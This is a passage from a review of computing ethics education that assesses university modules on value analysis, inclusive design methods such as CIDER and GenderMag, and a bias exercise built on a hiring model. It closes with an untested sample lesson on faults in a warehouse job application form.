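Entwistle found that examples worked better than general definitions and that students struggled most with the Google case. She suggests cutting one of the later items.

### Northeastern: fair treatment and fair results

Northeastern calls its approach Value Analysis in Design. Kopec and colleagues describe a version taught in two 100-minute sessions of a machine learning course. Students consider whether a hiring procedure can be fair both in how it treats people and in its results.

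In the first session, small groups list what makes treatment fair and what makes an outcome fair. They then play *Survival of the Best Fit*, a web game in which players try to design a fair hiring procedure. Afterwards, the class discusses whether any group's procedure met both lists of criteria. A good answer might be: "We gave everyone the same test and the same cutoff. But the test used software that only some colleges teach, so the results favoured their graduates. Teaching the software first would narrow the gap but delay hiring by a week."

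The second session covers the difference between legal and moral fairness and introduces value-sensitive design. The class analyses the game and an imaginary university admissions algorithm. Groups finish the admissions analysis at home, and teaching assistants grade it with a rubric. *Value Analysis Design* (Ricks, 2023) reports that students in a language-processing course instead analyse a tool that ranks candidates by their letters of recommendation.

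### A value analysis of a "culture fit" score

*Ethics*, a set of Northeastern course notes, divides value analysis into four steps and has students apply them to a résumé filter for a fictitious company, Shamazon. The same steps work on a single feature. For example, a vendor might offer the warehouse a "culture fit" score, which measures how closely an applicant's answers about work habits and hobbies resemble those of current staff.

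*Identify the stakeholders.* These include applicants, current staff, supervisors and the vendor.

*Identify their values.* Four matter most here: a fair chance, privacy, working well together, and saving time and money.

*Fill in a table of stakeholders and values.*

| | Fair chance | Privacy | Working well together | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Want to be judged on the work | May not want to reveal their religion or family life | Want colleagues who accept them | Want a short form |
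| Current staff | Want the same standard for promotion | May not want the vendor to keep their answers | Want people who do their share | Want vacancies filled, so they work fewer extra shifts |
| Supervisors | Want decisions they can defend | Want to avoid handling sensitive answers | Want few quarrels | Want to hire quickly |
| Vendor | Wants no discrimination claims | Wants data to improve the model | Wants clients to see good results | Wants one product for every client |

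*Students find the conflicts and decide what to do about them.* Supervisors want few quarrels, but the score measures how closely an applicant resembles the current staff. If most of the staff are young men who play football, a question about weekends will favour another one, whether or not he is easy to work with. The question may also reveal that an applicant goes to church or looks after her father.

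A better design would drop the questions about hobbies. Supervisors would name two behaviours the work needs, such as leaving clear notes for the next shift and asking for help with a heavy load. Every shortlisted applicant would answer the same questions about these, and a recruiter would score the answers with a written guide. At ten minutes per applicant, this would take 400 hours for 2,400 people but less than seven for a shortlist of 40, so it can't replace the first screen.

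A supervisor may still prefer people who are fun to work with. A good student says whether that is a reasonable basis for choosing someone, instead of pretending the redesign has removed the conflict. She may also recommend that the warehouse not buy the score. Goetze (2023), in *Value-Sensitive Design*, likewise has students complete a worksheet about social media and then make recommendations to the developers.

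The table is mostly guesswork until someone asks the people listed in it, so a teacher can improve the exercise by having each group interview one person who has done a similar job.

### Whether the modules work

Kopec and colleagues surveyed students before and after their modules in autumn 2021. They had registered their hypotheses and their rules for excluding responses in advance. Of 416 students in seven class sections, 189 gave usable answers to both surveys. Students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

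| Statement, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All technology design is value-laden at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Every design choice the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was confident I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

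The first three changes were statistically significant, and the largest equalled about a third of the students moving up one step. The last statement was a check, since no module can change how confident someone was before enrolling. But agreement with it rose by about as much as agreement with the one about moral implications. When the researchers compared the other changes with this one, only those for the first and third statements remained significant.

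After the modules, students also agreed that they were better at noticing ethical issues (4.13) and more motivated to address them (4.03). They tended to disagree that the module had made them better programmers (2.58), which the researchers take as a sign that students weren't just trying to please them. This is weak evidence, because students trying to please an ethics teacher would have little reason to say the module had improved their programming.

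The study had no comparison group, so other events that semester may explain some of the change. It also measured attitudes rather than the ability to analyse a design, as Kopec and colleagues acknowledge.

More recent evaluations mostly have the same weaknesses. *Embedded Ethics in CS* (Farghally, Seyam and Ellis, 2025) compared students' answers before and after ethics assignments in three Virginia Tech courses, with 444, 121 and 38 students. In the two larger courses, students became more confident that they could reason about ethical issues and defend their positions. In the smallest, only one of six ratings rose significantly, perhaps because there were so few students or because they had already taken a required ethics course. In *Assessing Student Learning on AI Ethics Through a Case Study* (Haughey, Mann and Oca, 2026), 37 students at Duke rated their understanding of bias in machine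 learning at 3.3 before a session on the Amazon case and 4.5 after it. Neither study had a comparison group, and students who feel more confident may not be more skilled.

Adding more ethics modules may not help much. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), which appears in the University of Toronto Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, describes a study in which students who took several modules in one semester gained no more confidence than those who took one. Students' confidence fell between semesters and recovered after the next module. The researchers concluded that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough. A later Toronto study suggests that modules may help students recognise ethical issues in work placements, but the team calls for more research.

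Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, came closer to testing a skill. They compared 67 students from a semester-long technology ethics course with 315 other students at the same university. Participants first read about products in development, with no mention of ethics, and listed what the developers should consider. The ethics students showed more awareness of possible harms. But they had chosen both the course and the study, so they may have already been more alert to harms. A semester also gives far more practice than two sessions.

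Ethics teaching may also increase students' faith in technical solutions. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. Those who had taken an ethics or professionalism course felt better able to deal with ethical problems, but they also had slightly more faith in technical solutions. One statement used to measure this faith was that the right techniques can always correct biases in datasets. The survey can't show that the courses caused either difference. Teachers should still watch for this belief, because correcting the data won't fix a badly chosen target.

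### Vocabulary without skill

Ricks lists several weaknesses of Northeastern's own approach: it uses a lot of jargon, students may not remember the method after only a session or two, and outcomes are hard to assess. A student might use the word "stakeholder" in every answer and still build a form that leaves out older applicants because its menu of graduation years starts in 1980.

In *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, Ferdman and Ratti (2024) argue that programs rarely specify what students should learn to do. They compare ethical judgment to skills such as skiing, which people acquire through repeated practice. Placing modules in several courses could in principle provide this repetition. The Toronto results show that later modules restored students' confidence, but they provide little evidence about whether students' analysis improved.

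Grading doesn't solve the problem by itself. Dougherty cites a review which found that students who see no value in a graded ethics lesson tend to satisfy the rubric without engaging with the questions.

A university could test the skill directly by giving students an ordinary specification for a screening tool, with no mention of ethics, before and after the module and asking what they would change. Graders who didn't know which answers came first would count the value choices each student found. Half the class sections, chosen at random, would take the module later and serve as a comparison group.

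### Teaching the neutrality thesis fairly

Some modules treat the disputed claim that all technology reflects values as settled. Ricks presents the argument that all technology involves design, all design involves choices, and all choices reflect values, so all technologies reflect values. Pitt could accept that people made choices and still deny that the finished object contains any values. In *Hidden Values*, Little, Edenberg and colleagues advertise a workshop on how algorithms "embody the values of their authors", without indicating that anyone disagrees. The Northeastern researchers counted greater agreement with "all technology design is value-laden" as success, so a student who agreed less after finding a good counterexample would have lowered the result.

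Teachers can reply that they don't have to treat every disputed claim as an open question, and that most philosophers of technology reject the view that technology is value-neutral. Dougherty adds that teaching technical material as if it had no ethical content is also a choice. He advises teachers to pose questions and to grade students' reasoning, whatever conclusion they reach. This seems right, though he offers arguments for it rather than data.

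It also helps to discuss a narrower claim, such as that a tool can't decide who gets an interview unless somebody weighs one kind of mistake against another. A class on the neutrality thesis could go like this:

1. Before any discussion, students write down whether they think a screening tool can be neutral, and why.
2. The teacher presents Pitt's argument as strongly as possible, before mentioning any scandal. She hands out the specification of the warehouse's gap filter, a simple date calculation, and asks students to point to the value in it.
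3. Half the groups defend neutrality and half attack it. Then they swap sides.
4. Students write down which part of the thesis they still accept. The teacher grades them on whether they state the opposing argument in a form its supporters would recognise, and answer it.

Two students could disagree about where the filter's values lie and both deserve full marks. One might write that they lie in how people use it, since a charity could use the same filter to find people who have been out of work for six months and offer them training. The other might reply that this is true of the date calculation, but that the warehouse's version hides applicants from the recruiter and gives them no space to explain a gap, which would make no sense for the charity.

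## Teaching students to find bias in interfaces and data

A student can argue well about the values in a filter and still not notice that a form rejects two-letter surnames. In *Changing the Online Climate via the Online Students*, Letaw, Garcia and colleagues cite a survey in which 49% of computing lecturers had seen students struggle to recognise or prevent the effects of their own biases on the software they designed. Some teachers therefore give students a product or dataset and have them look for bias in it.

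### Listing what a design takes for granted

CIDER is a classroom exercise for finding the assumptions a design makes about its users. Its name stands for its five stages, which Oleson, Solomon and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Inclusive Design Skills with the CIDER Assumption Elicitation Technique*, describe roughly like this:

1. *Critique.* The teacher chooses a real product. Each student spends three to five minutes listing assumptions it makes about people's abilities, surroundings or equipment.
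2. *Imagine.* The student picks one assumption and writes a sentence or two about someone who can't use the product because it is false.
3. *Design.* She lists changes that would prevent this, aiming for ten or more.
4. *Expand.* The teacher merges everyone's assumptions into one list, fills obvious gaps and shares it.
5. *Repeat.* Each student picks an assumption she had missed and goes through the second and third stages again.

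The second stage is meant to discourage stereotyping by having students describe the obstacles a person faces rather than the traits of a type of person. The fourth stage helps students who know little about a subject such as blindness learn from classmates who know more.

Oleson taught the method to 40 students in an eleven-week design course at the University of Washington, held online because of the pandemic. The students examined five products on their own, one a week, and listed 1,259 assumptions. The researchers sorted these into nine types. For some of these types, the table shows how many of the 40 students named each one. It also gives an average calculated from the counts for all nine.

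| | Keyboard and mouse | Zoom | University web page | Google Home | Touchscreen toaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 28 | 18 | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| Hearing | 0 | 13 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Language and literacy | 10 | 17 | 23 | 12 | 23 |
| Cognition | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average number of types per student | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Oleson and colleagues conclude that students became aware of more kinds of bias over time. Their evidence is a running total of the types each student had named at least once, which averaged 3.2 of nine after the first product and 7.4 after the fifth. That total can't fall, and it would rise even if students learned nothing, because different products bring different types to mind. A talking speaker suggests hearing, for example. The number of types that students found in a single product hardly changed. They may still have improved, since the later products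 may have been harder, but a teacher would have to compare products of known difficulty to find out.

The table still gives teachers a reason to vary the products. A class that examined only web pages might never think about hearing. Even with five varied products, only 11 students mentioned cognition, such as whether a font suits people with dyslexia.

Students also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each week. The median for identifying a design's assumptions rose from 55 to 90, but the median for building a prototype, which the exercise doesn't teach, also rose by 35 points, so the whole course probably made students more confident. Confidence is also an imperfect measure because noticing one's own blind spots can lower it. One student's median rating for inclusive design fell from 40 to 35 after the first exercise, which the student called "a reality check", and later reached 90.

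In the tenth week, teams applied the method to their own prototypes, and almost all found this harder than criticising other people's work. One team thought its design was "practically perfect" until it reread its old lists of assumptions. This difficulty matters if the skill is to carry over to a job, where people mostly have to find faults in their own work.

In interviews about a month after the course, two of six students said they had used what they learned in later design projects. That is encouraging, but students who volunteer for interviews may have liked the course more than most, and nobody inspected the projects.

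### GenderMag in ordinary computing courses

GenderMag, a method of checking software step by step from the viewpoint of invented users such as Abby, has had larger classroom trials. *"Regular" CS x Inclusive Design = Smarter Students and Greater Diversity* (Garcia, Morreale and colleagues, 2023) describes how 13 lecturers at one US university added parts of the method to 12 courses, with 613 students taking part over a year. The changes were small. For example, students assigned to write a program might also have to consider whether it would work well for Abby (called "Abi" in the current version). In the final-year courses, students used the method on their own projects.

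The researchers classified 42 responses from three classes, some written by teams. In 23, the writers had used GenderMag to design, build or evaluate something. Seven described an idea from it, seven merely recalled it, and five showed no learning. These responses are better evidence than a confidence rating because they come from students' work. But the assignments told students to use GenderMag, so the responses don't show whether anyone would use it without being asked.

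Garcia and colleagues also report that the share of students who failed, withdrew or didn't finish fell by more than half in the courses that included GenderMag. This is probably weak evidence of GenderMag's effect, because teaching in the comparison year was mostly remote during the pandemic, and the share also fell in courses that hadn't changed. Compared with the period before the pandemic, the drop wasn't statistically significant, though students in the changed courses earned more high grades.

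Letaw and colleagues came closer to testing a skill. In an online software engineering course at Oregon State University, students revised app designs using a list of GenderMag guidelines. Experts compared 12 designs before and after revision, without knowing which students had used the guidelines. Eight were by students who had used them, and four were by students from an earlier term who hadn't. One revised hiking app, for example, supported users better on six of the ten traits the experts checked.

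Hiding the method from the judges was a good precaution, but the paper gives examples rather than an overall score for each group. The experts also judged the designs by the same traits the guidelines cover, so the test can show that students followed the guidelines, but not that more people could use the apps. Fewer than 10% of the students in the classes agreed to take part in the research, and they may have been the most enthusiastic.

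Three students objected that the lessons encouraged gender stereotypes. A teacher could respond by pointing to the class's own answers. Of the 34 software engineering students who described how they use technology, nine were mostly like Abi, and four of those nine were men.

Lecturers need training too, since most of them don't specialise in design. Garcia, Morreale and colleagues (2024) followed 18 lecturers through a training curriculum and report that it prepared 88% of them to teach such skills. This result covers only the lecturers, and their students might still learn little.

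### A hiring model trained on invented résumés

Haughey and colleagues built their session at Duke around Amazon's abandoned recruiting program. Since Amazon's data aren't public, they used a synthetic dataset of résumés made to imitate those of a technology company with few women. After a lecture, students worked in pairs on a prepared Python notebook. They trained a model to choose applicants, saw that it was biased against women, tried several ways to reduce the bias and observed how accuracy changed.

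Two of the remedies change the mix of training examples. *Undersampling* drops some examples from the larger group, and *oversampling* repeats examples from the smaller one. Students commented that both have major weaknesses. For example, suppose the data contain 800 men, of whom the company hired 40%, and 200 equally qualified women, of whom it hired 20%. Using each woman's record four times gives 800 records for each group, but the hiring rate for women is still 20%, so the model trains on more examples of the same prejudice.

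The 37 students who answered both surveys rated their ability to judge whether a model is biased at 2.6 out of 5 before the session and 3.8 after it. The researchers call this a gain of about 50%, because the rating rose by half the distance to the maximum. The gain is in students' ratings of themselves, and nobody tested whether they could detect more bias in a new model. Machine learning students' ratings of their ability to propose remedies rose 54% by the same measure, and ethics students' rose 36%. The researchers suggest that students with less programming experience need extra help, such as a partner who can code.

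The researchers also count agreement with a mistaken survey statement as conceptual understanding. The statement says that models are "only as unbiased as the data" used to train them, but a model trained on accurate data can still be unfair because of its target or cutoff. A student who understood this might reasonably agree less with the statement after the session, but average agreement rose.

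Some students also concluded that removing bias always reduces accuracy. It sometimes does, depending on how accuracy is defined. Suppose 40 of 100 women are qualified, and prejudiced recruiters hired only 20 of those 40. A model that picks all 40 is right about every woman but matches the company's records in only 80 cases, while a model that copies the recruiters matches them in all 100. A teacher can show this with invented data, because whoever invents the applicants also decides which are qualified.

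### Students who deny bias, and students who assume it

When a computer scientist and two librarians gave a lecture on biased algorithms at Boise State University in 2019, some students argued that algorithm bias didn't exist or disputed its definition. *Raising Algorithm Bias Awareness Among Computer Science Students* (Ramachandran, Cutchin and Fu, 2021) describes how the three then changed their examples. They dropped a case about résumé software because they couldn't explain, step by step, how the bias got in.

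One teaching example is a program that US health services used to identify high-risk patients. It predicted the cost of people's care instead of how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less, and the program rated them healthier than they were. Students can follow each step and learn to ask what a program is predicting.

Ramachandran and colleagues report that the clearer cases ended the defensive questions. These cases may well have helped, but the researchers also taught different students and revised their definition of bias, so it is hard to say how much the cases contributed. Another of their new cases is less convincing. A married couple with joint assets received different credit scores, which the researchers say only a biased algorithm could explain. But two people can share their assets and still have different incomes or borrowing histories.

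When the facts were unclear, students at Boise State tended to argue that there was no bias, while those at the University of Southern California often argued that there was. Both groups were deciding before they had enough evidence. Teaching students only to be suspicious would help the first group but make the second group more likely to see bias without enough evidence. The researchers tried to measure learning in one class of 20, but only four students completed the test.

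### A sample lesson

The following 90-minute lesson is an untested example based on these exercises. Mozilla Foundation's *Inclusive HCI Exercise* (2023) combines individual homework with a group activity to challenge the idea of a "universal user", and the same division would work here. For homework, students could try to fill in a real application form using only a keyboard.

In class they get a form for a packing job at the warehouse. The work involves reading labels and lifting boxes. The teacher has planted five faults:

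| What the form requires | What it assumes | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A surname of at least three letters | Nobody is called Li, Ng or Wu | Accept any length |
| A code from a text message, valid for 60 seconds | The applicant has a phone to hand, a signal and quick fingers | Offer email and allow ten minutes |
| A reason for leaving the last job: "dismissed", "better pay" or "contract ended" | Nobody leaves because of illness or to look after a relative | Drop the question |
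| Dragging pictures of boxes onto shelves with a mouse | Anyone who can pack a box can control a mouse | Use real boxes, or add a keyboard version |
| 300 words in English on "why you want to join us" | Anyone who can read a label can write an essay | Ask two short questions about the work |

A sixth question is meant to identify students who object to everything. Applicants read that the job involves lifting boxes of up to 15 kilograms, then state whether they can do this, with or without an adjustment. Some people will have to answer no, but the question is about the work itself.

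The teacher also hands out invented results for two groups of applicants:

| | First language English | Another first language |
|---|---|---|
| Started the form | 500 | 300 |
| Gave up at the essay | 20 | 90 |
| Gave up elsewhere | 30 | 30 |
| Finished the form | 450 | 180 |
| Advanced by the scoring model | 180 | 72 |

The lesson could run like this:

1. *Ten minutes.* Before any teaching, students look for faults in a different short form. Half get one for a library job and half get one for a café job.
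2. *Ten minutes.* Each student lists the assumptions in the warehouse form.
3. *Fifteen minutes.* She chooses one, describes someone it would stop and lists repairs.
4. *Fifteen minutes.* The teacher merges the lists, and each student works on an assumption she missed.
5. *Thirty minutes.* Pairs analyse the results and discuss which differences are unfair.
6. *Ten minutes.* Students look for faults in whichever short form they haven't seen.

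In the fifth step, pairs should find that the model advances 40% of the people in each group who finish, an impact ratio of 1.00. Of those who start, it advances 36% of the first group and 24% of the second, a ratio of 0.67. This gap is too large to attribute to chance (*z* ≈ 3.5).

They can then estimate what would happen without the essay. If everyone who gave up at the essay had finished, and the model had advanced 40% of them too, it would have advanced 188 of the 500 and 108 of the 300. The ratio would be about 0.96. Students should acknowledge that the 40% is a guess, because people who gave up might have scored differently.

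| Part | Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Five faults | 10 | For each, one mark for the assumption and whom it stops, and one for a repair that still lets the employer learn what it needs |
| Lifting question | 2 | A reason why it is fair for this job |
| Results | 4 | The selection rates and ratios for people who finished and people who started |
| Cause | 2 | A link between the gap and the essay, and a way to check it |
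| Judgment | 2 | A reason why the essay is or isn't fair for this job |

Some students will blame only the data and suggest training the model on more people whose first language isn't English. But the model already advances both groups of finishers at the same rate, and most of the loss happens before it scores anyone. Others will see the ratio of 1.00 and stop looking for bias.

A student may also mistake the ratio of 0.67 for proof of unfairness. It shows only that one group fares worse, so she still has to consider what the job requires. It might be reasonable to require the same essay from someone applying to write the warehouse's safety manuals. Another student may write that "foreigners can't write English", which is a false stereotype. It is more accurate to say that some people who could do the warehouse job can't write 300 words in English.

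Fixes for bias can also fail. Telling applicants to have a friend write the essay leaves the barrier in place, and the employer then assesses the friend's English instead of the applicant's.

The two short forms of the test let the teacher measure whether students find more faults after the lesson. Half the class takes the forms in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for learning. Students may still improve from having practised once, so a second class could take both forms before the lesson to measure the effect of practice alone.

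A test on the day of the lesson can't show whether the skill lasts or whether students use it on their own work. A term later, the teacher could collect forms the students built for another course, where nobody mentioned bias, and mix them with forms by students who haven't had the lesson. People of different ages and abilities would try to fill in the forms, and the teacher would count how many people got stuck on each one.
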